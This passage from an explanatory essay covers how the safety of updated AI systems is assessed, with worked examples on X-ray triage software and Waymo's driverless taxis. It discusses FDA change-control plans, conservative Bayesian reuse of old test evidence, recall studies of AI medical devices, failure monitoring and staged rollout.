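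The maker had fixed the margin in advance, so it could not choose a more convenient one after seeing the results. But 10 points is a wide margin. If the X-ray software were allowed the same loss, it could go from missing 1 in 1,000 urgent films to missing 101 in 1,000. The maker also tested version 2 on the patients from version 1's main study. If it keeps using them for later versions, the results will become less trustworthy, as happens with any test set that is reused.

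Quality could also fall gradually over a series of updates if each version were allowed to be slightly worse than the one before. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues avoided this by comparing version 2 with the version the FDA originally authorised. The FDA has a similar rule for makers who seek clearance for a new product because it resembles an older one. They must compare the new product with the older one as it was before any changes made under the older product's plan.

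Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 among the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, more than half of them in radiology. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new submission.

A maker of X-ray software could plan for retraining, and perhaps for new types of X-ray machine. It can't do much in advance about a supplier that replaces a model without notice, because it can't test the new model before patients are exposed to it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the argument that a system can change safely into claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developers make and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for changes is adequate. An unannounced update by a supplier undermines the third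 claim, even if the new model is good.

### How much of the old record still counts

After a system changes, assessors often either keep all the old evidence or discard it. A middle way is to use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs and calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to updates of driverless cars.

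Let $p$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and $\epsilon$ a much lower rate that the developers were aiming for. Before testing, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the old version met the lower rate, and confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The old version then gets through $n$ cases without a failure, and the new version gets through $m$. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ add up to more than 1, and the old version could be almost perfect, the assessor's confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least

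$$\frac{(\theta+\phi-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n+m}}{(\theta+\phi-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n+m} + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n+m} + (1-\phi)(1-p)^{m}}$$

The numerator covers the case where both versions are good. The term with $1-\theta$ covers the case where both are only about as good as the limit, which becomes less likely as either version succeeds. The term with $1-\phi$ covers the case where the old version is almost perfect and the new one is at the limit. Only successes with the new version can make this last case less likely, because an almost perfect old version would have passed any number of tests.

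In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that a car causes deaths at a hundredth of the human rate. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The developers then update the software, and the table shows how much more testing the assessor needs to be 95% confident about the new version. The last column applies the same formula to the X-ray software. Here the assessor started out 90% confident that version 5 missed at most 1 in 10,000 urgent films, and then saw it read 830 urgent films without a miss.

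| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further urgent films without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 240 |
| 80% | 170 million | About 2,200 |

At 80%, version 6 needs more testing than version 5 did. The assessor had strong reasons to believe that version 5 met its target, but is less sure how version 6 compares with it. An assessor with equally strong direct reasons to believe that version 6 meets its target could ignore version 5's record and ask for 830 films again.

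A longer record for the old version doesn't necessarily help. If version 5 had read 4,603 urgent films without a miss instead of 830, an assessor who was 80% confident that the update had not made the software worse would need about 2,400 films for version 6, slightly more than before. An assessor who was 99% confident would need none. The number of films needed depends mostly on this confidence, $\phi$, which is hard to justify from experience. To support a $\phi$ of 99% at the 95% confidence level, a maker would need a history of about 300 comparable updates, none of which made the software worse.

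*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has operated in a city through the winter and will now operate there in summer with the same software. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter's driving and 9% of the summer's, so an assessor might be 90% confident that the car will do no worse in summer than in winter. With a target of 1 failure in 1,000 situations, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

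A new X-ray machine, unlike summer driving, gives the hospital no general reason to expect easier conditions. The two-centre study described at the beginning suggests that the hospital might reuse some of its record if the new machine has the same type of response function as the old one. Otherwise, it should test the software again.

### Recalls of medical AI

The performance of approved systems is easiest to study in American medicine, where the FDA publishes lists of both authorised devices and recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the recall records of November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors.

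About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for all devices cleared the same way. That figure is a share of the recalls, not of all devices. About 97% of the devices went their first year without a recall, and 92% went five years.

Most of the devices had gone through the 510(k) procedure, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not require prospective tests on patients. Among the recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies, 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public companies had no reported clinical validation. After adjusting for other factors, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation.

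The odds of recall were also 5.9 times as high for devices from public companies, which made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that their devices are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

A newer study is less conclusive about validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Their makers recalled 43, half of them within 458 days.

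| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These large differences may partly reflect the different kinds of device in each group. Software sold together with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such factors, the estimated chance of a recall within a year, for a typical device with no reported safety problem, was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty was much larger than the difference, since the first estimate ranged from about 1% to 13% and the second from about 2% to 17%. The two studies also draw on largely the same devices, so they do not independently confirm each other.

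Problems with how people used the device stood out. Ren and colleagues suggest that some may arise when hospitals use devices in settings unlike the original ones. That would fit the case of the new X-ray machine, but the records are not detailed enough to show how often this happens.

A low recall rate is weak evidence of reliability. Software that misses 8 in 1,000 urgent films may never be recalled if its maker claimed nothing better in the instructions. Lee and colleagues could not count updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so their figures may omit repairs to serious faults. Recall records also do not show whether patients benefit. Researchers have hardly ever measured that, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates.

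### Waymo's audits, record and recalls

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much more detailed public record. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, has audited some of Waymo's safety procedures, including remote assistance, in which staff provide information when a car's software can't reliably determine how to proceed. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

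Other evidence from the same month was less favourable. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The car website Carscoops reported two recalls, one with no fix yet, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

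| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Waymo has certain procedures and follows them | How often the cars crash |
| 82% fewer injury crashes | The cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same kinds of trip | Deaths, new conditions of use and later software versions |
| Recalls | The cars had faults, and Waymo acknowledged them | How many faults remain |
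| Freeway ban | The cars handled some freeway closures badly | How often this happens per mile |

The injury figure is strong evidence because injury crashes are fairly common. If human drivers had 3 per million miles, an invented rate, they would have 810 in 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 146. Chance could easily have made that count 24 higher or lower, so the true reduction would be between about 79% and 85%. The choice of human drivers for the comparison is a bigger source of uncertainty. Many people don't report minor crashes, and Waymo made the comparison itself.

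Deaths are far rarer. At the American rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles. With two deaths, it could not rule out twice the human rate. Zhao and colleagues' method is even stricter. A single death would raise the mileage their assessor needs from 69 million to about 1.6 billion.

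The injury figure alone is not enough to infer that deaths have also fallen by 82%. Such a fall is plausible, since a car that avoids most crashes should avoid most fatal ones. But most injury crashes are minor, and a car could be excellent at avoiding collisions at city junctions yet still dangerous at a freeway closure, where traffic is much faster.

The ban therefore doesn't contradict the 82%. If nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, they wouldn't appear in a count of injury crashes. They are evidence about freeway driving, which may account for few of the miles so far but a larger share of the possible deaths.

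### Noticing failures

All this evidence is available only after people have been exposed to the system, and only if somebody notices the failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. No child was hurt, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, discovered it from cameras on its buses, and recorded further cases after Waymo tried to fix the software.

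Hospitals have no such cameras. Suppose the X-ray software signs off normal films by itself and misses 8 of the 1,000 urgent films in a year. If radiologists reread a random 10% of the films it signs off, they have a 43% chance of finding none of the eight. If the software misses one urgent film, which is exactly the hospital's limit, they have a 10% chance of finding it.

A safety system can also hide the information needed to judge it. When a driverless car's monitor makes the car brake and there is no crash, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The reconstruction depends on a model of how other drivers would have behaved, and that model may be wrong.

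Gradual changes are especially hard to notice. If the patients or machines change so that the software misses 2 in 1,000 urgent films instead of 1, a hospital with 1,000 urgent films a year will see about two misses a year instead of one. The hospital would need about ten years of records to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the change, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Twenty similar hospitals that pooled their records would need six months. The maker is best placed to organise this pooling, if the hospitals report which version, settings and machines they use.

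If the average brightness of films or the share of patients flagged jumps on the day a new machine arrives, hospital staff can investigate sooner than if they waited to count missed cases. Monitoring for this kind of change, called data drift, is part of the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. But inputs can change without causing harm, and a new type of urgent case may be too rare to affect any average.

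Other substitutes for counting failures can mislead. Developers of driverless cars often report how often a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in this figure useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. The figure might fall because the car has improved, or because its drivers have become less cautious.

### Widening use in stages

Despite these weaknesses, experience with a system in use can justify gradually expanding that use. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that nobody may be able to prove before release that a self-driving car is safe enough. They argue that developers could still release it if they expect it to be acceptably safe and can rely on feedback from use to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly.

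Restricting the first stages of use limits the harm if the developers turn out to be wrong. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider this practice inevitable and have proposed a conservative Bayesian method for controlling the risk as use expands.

If the X-ray software has a clean record on $n$ urgent films, that rules out miss rates above about $3/n$. A product at that limit would miss about three of the next $n$ urgent films on average. A hospital that starts with its clean trial of 300 films can therefore double its record in stages, to 600, 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800, and face about three misses per stage if the product is at the limit each time. If it had gone straight from the trial to another 4,500 urgent films, a product at the limit of 10 in 1,000 would have missed about 45.

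The hospital can also make early misses less harmful. It might first run the software without showing anyone the results, then use it only to reorder the queue. Radiologists would still read every film within four hours and could notice most misses. At 1,000 urgent films a year, the hospital would need nearly five years to reach 4,800, unless it could pool results with similar hospitals.

Letting the software sign off films is a much bigger step than the doublings before it. This step largely fails Koopman and Wagner's condition about feedback, because a missed nodule may be discovered only years later, as cancer. The hospital would have to create the feedback by having radiologists reread a large random sample of the films.

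A staged plan also needs a rule for returning to an earlier stage. When California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, it let them continue on city streets, so one serious kind of failure did not end the whole service. The hospital could decide in advance that a missed collapsed lung, an unannounced update or a new X-ray machine would send the software back to the stage where radiologists read every film promptly.
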